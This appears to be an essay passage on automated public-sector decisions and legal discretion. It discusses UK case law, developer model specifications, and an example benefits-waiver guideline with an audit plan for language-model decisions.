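*Discretion restated* (Capsticks, 2026) describes a recent ruling that applied the principle strictly. Ms Hippolyte applied to stay in the UK under the Windrush Scheme, which is mainly for long-settled people from Commonwealth countries and their families. The Home Office refused because she had not lived in the country continuously for the required period. It said that because she did not meet this requirement, it had not considered using its discretion. The High Court held that failing to consider discretion was unlawful, but it let the refusal stand because a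 proper decision would very probably have been the same. The Court of Appeal disagreed that the refusal could stand, because predicting the result meant deciding a question that belonged to the Home Office.

The Court of Appeal also held that a decision-maker must be willing to consider any factor, and that an authority cannot refuse to consider a request just because it came on the wrong form. Capsticks, a law firm, warns public bodies against letting a "computer says no" approach take over as they automate more decisions.

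To comply, an automated decider would have to let applicants raise facts that its designers did not foresee. A menu of ten standard excuses would not be enough without a space to write something else. Whoever or whatever reads the answer must also have the power to depart from the policy. Code that compares a debt with a threshold can safely grant waivers, as the automatic tax relief does, but it cannot make the final decision to refuse one if the law gives the authority discretion.

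A language model can read whatever an applicant writes, so it is better suited to this duty than older software. But reading a letter is not enough if nothing in it could change the decision. An agency could test its model on files with overwhelming grounds for an exception. If the model refuses them all, the agency has in effect adopted a blanket rule. The same is true if an official reviews the model's refusals and confirms every one.

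Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, points out in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons but often requires them where fairness demands it. Courts are reluctant to accept justifications written after the decision, so an agency should keep the reasons that its system recorded at the time. Sales also sees an advantage in automation here, because a well-designed system can leave a good record for later review.

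It is still uncertain how far these principles will reach. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, wrote that nobody clearly understood how English administrative law would apply to automated decisions, and courts have since had few chances to settle the question. The rule does not apply where Parliament has fixed the outcome, and it does not require a shop to consider a customer's complaint about a torn shirt.

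### What developers tell their models

A commercial language model comes to an agency with general guidance built in. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave and use them in training. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation and can defeat their own purpose. It accepts firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, have no exceptions.

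OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in 2025, arranges instructions in a hierarchy. The company deploying the model and its users can change the defaults lower in the hierarchy, but not the rules at the top. OpenAI asks its models to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

Both companies therefore say that when an operator's policy did not foresee a case, the model should work out what the operator would most plausibly have wanted. Anthropic adds that Claude should follow a restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could have a reason for it, even an unstated one, and should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere.

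This is close to Aristotle's test of what the lawmaker would have decided if present, and it is hard to apply when the operator might have decided either way. Anthropic's reasons for firm rules also apply to waivers, since applicants can gain money by manipulating the model. An agency should therefore state how far its model may go in making exceptions.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that developers and legal theorists are working on the same problem of how to get a powerful decision-maker to behave well in situations nobody described in advance. A judge starts from statutes, looks for patterns in earlier cases and extends them to the new one. A language model similarly extends patterns in its training data. When several extensions fit equally well, as with the man who hid a new job, a judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy. Developers try to give models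 principles for making the same kind of choice.

Caputo compares two training methods with two theories of law. In constitutional AI, a developer writes down general principles, and the model learns by using them to criticise and revise its own answers. He relates this to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law through the principles that best fit and justify it. In case-based methods, the model works from decided examples. Caputo relates these to Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy, in which people can agree about a case without agreeing on a general theory. He wants developers to combine rules and cases more carefully than they have so far.

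The experiment that trained models on people's explanations gives this some support, because explained decisions on one subject improved the models' decisions on others. Caputo also cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought lawmakers find it hard to regulate the future because they don't know what facts will arise and haven't yet decided what they would want if those facts did. More examples help with the first problem, but only a person with authority over the policy can decide what the policy should aim for.

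The comparison with judges is weaker on precedent. A lawyer can show a judge an earlier case, and the judge must follow it or explain why it is different. Nobody can do that with training data, which influences a model's output without appearing in its reasons. An agency that wants its past decisions to work as precedents should therefore keep them in a collection that the model searches and cites and that applicants can read.

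### A guideline for overpaid benefits

The following guideline combines a presumptive outcome with reasons, precedents and referral. It keeps the two limits from the original waiver rule.

1. The agency recovers overpayments, but it does not demand money from people who acted honestly and would suffer hardship by repaying.
2. Waive the debt if it is under $2,000 and the household's income is under $30,000 a year. Otherwise, recover it in instalments.
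3. Depart from point 2, in either direction, only if a fact that the two limits ignore makes the result clearly contrary to point 1. Being just over a limit is not such a fact. Wrong advice from the agency's staff is one, and so is knowingly keeping money that the recipient can easily repay.
4. Before refusing a waiver, ask in plain language whether there is anything else the agency should know, and look for it in the agency's own records.
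5. For every departure, record the deciding fact, where it appears and why the limits do not allow for it.
6. Send the case to an official if nobody can check the deciding fact, if no example or earlier decision covers it, or if the departure would go against the recipient.

The woman on $30,400 is over the income limit, so under point 2 the system should recover her $1,800. It then asks her, under point 4, whether there is anything else, and she mentions her phone call. The contact log shows that staff told her the payments were correct. She had reported her income honestly and spent the money on rent, so the system waives the debt and records the call as its reason. A neighbour with the same income who received no bad advice would still have to repay.

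The retired man with an income of $25,000 meets both limits, so point 2 would clear his debt. But in his reply to the agency's notice, he says he had wondered about the extra money for months, and his file shows large savings. A departure would go against him, so the case is sent to an official, who asks for his side. If he had thought the extra money was a yearly increase, he would have acted honestly and would keep the waiver. But he says he knew it was a mistake, so the official recovers the debt.

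He cannot complain that the condition was secret, because the agency published point 3. But he lost his waiver by being candid. The system would have cleared the debt at once if he had left one sentence out of his reply. The agency might decide that recovering money from a few frank people is not worth discouraging honest letters, and remove the downward departure from the guideline.

The third applicant earns $34,000 and owes $1,900. She writes that a violent partner controlled the account that received the payments, and that she has since left him. She has no police report. Point 2 again leads to recovery, and nobody can confirm the central fact, so the system passes her case to an official. He finds that the payments went into a joint account and that she changed her address in the week she says she left. Neither fact proves violence, but both fit what she wrote, so he waives the debt.

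Another official might have refused her. The guideline reduces that risk for later applicants because the decision becomes a precedent. The system can now waive a debt itself when its records show that someone else controlled the money, which is easier to check than what happened at home.

### Auditing the guideline with five criteria

The agency also needs to know whether the system follows the guideline well. Ori Katz's five criteria, as listed by Bar-Ilan University, can serve as headings for an audit. The table gives one possible test for each.

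| Criterion | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the system's decisions with files on which at least nine of ten officials agreed | It gets most exceptional cases wrong |
| Consistency | Submit the same file several times, then again with the letter reworded | The decision changes |
| Bias | Change only the recipient's name or ethnicity | Decisions change more often against one group |
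| Sensitivity | Remove the telephone call from one file and add it to another | The decision stays the same |
| Persuasiveness | Ask officials and former applicants whether the reasons justify the decision | Readers cannot tell which fact mattered |

A single accuracy figure can hide the most important failures. If 50 of 1,000 files deserve a departure, a system that never departs is right 95% of the time. The agency should report results on the exceptional files separately and test more of them than a random sample would contain. If it tests only 50 exceptional files and the system gets 35 right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%.

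Detecting bias takes many files. Suppose the agency changes the name in 1,000 files and the decision changes in 40 of them, 30 times from a waiver to a refusal and 10 times the other way. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in 500 tests. The net effect is 20 extra refusals per 1,000 files. Few people would notice that from individual cases, but it would affect 2,000 people in 100,000.

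The tests for bias and sensitivity both change one fact and check whether the decision changes. They differ only in whether the fact ought to matter, so the agency has to settle that before it starts. For example, a name should never affect the decision, but the telephone call should. The number of children in a household is less clear, because it affects hardship but the guideline does not mention it. If auditors cannot agree on which test it belongs to, the guideline needs a sentence saying whether it should matter.

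Persuasiveness is the hardest of the five to interpret, since a language model can argue well for a wrong decision. The agency could have the model write reasons for both outcomes on 100 files where the right outcome is agreed, and show each reader only one version. If readers accept the reasons for the wrong outcome almost as often as those for the right one, persuasive reasons are little evidence that a decision is right. In that case, officials who receive referred cases should see the file before the model's draft.
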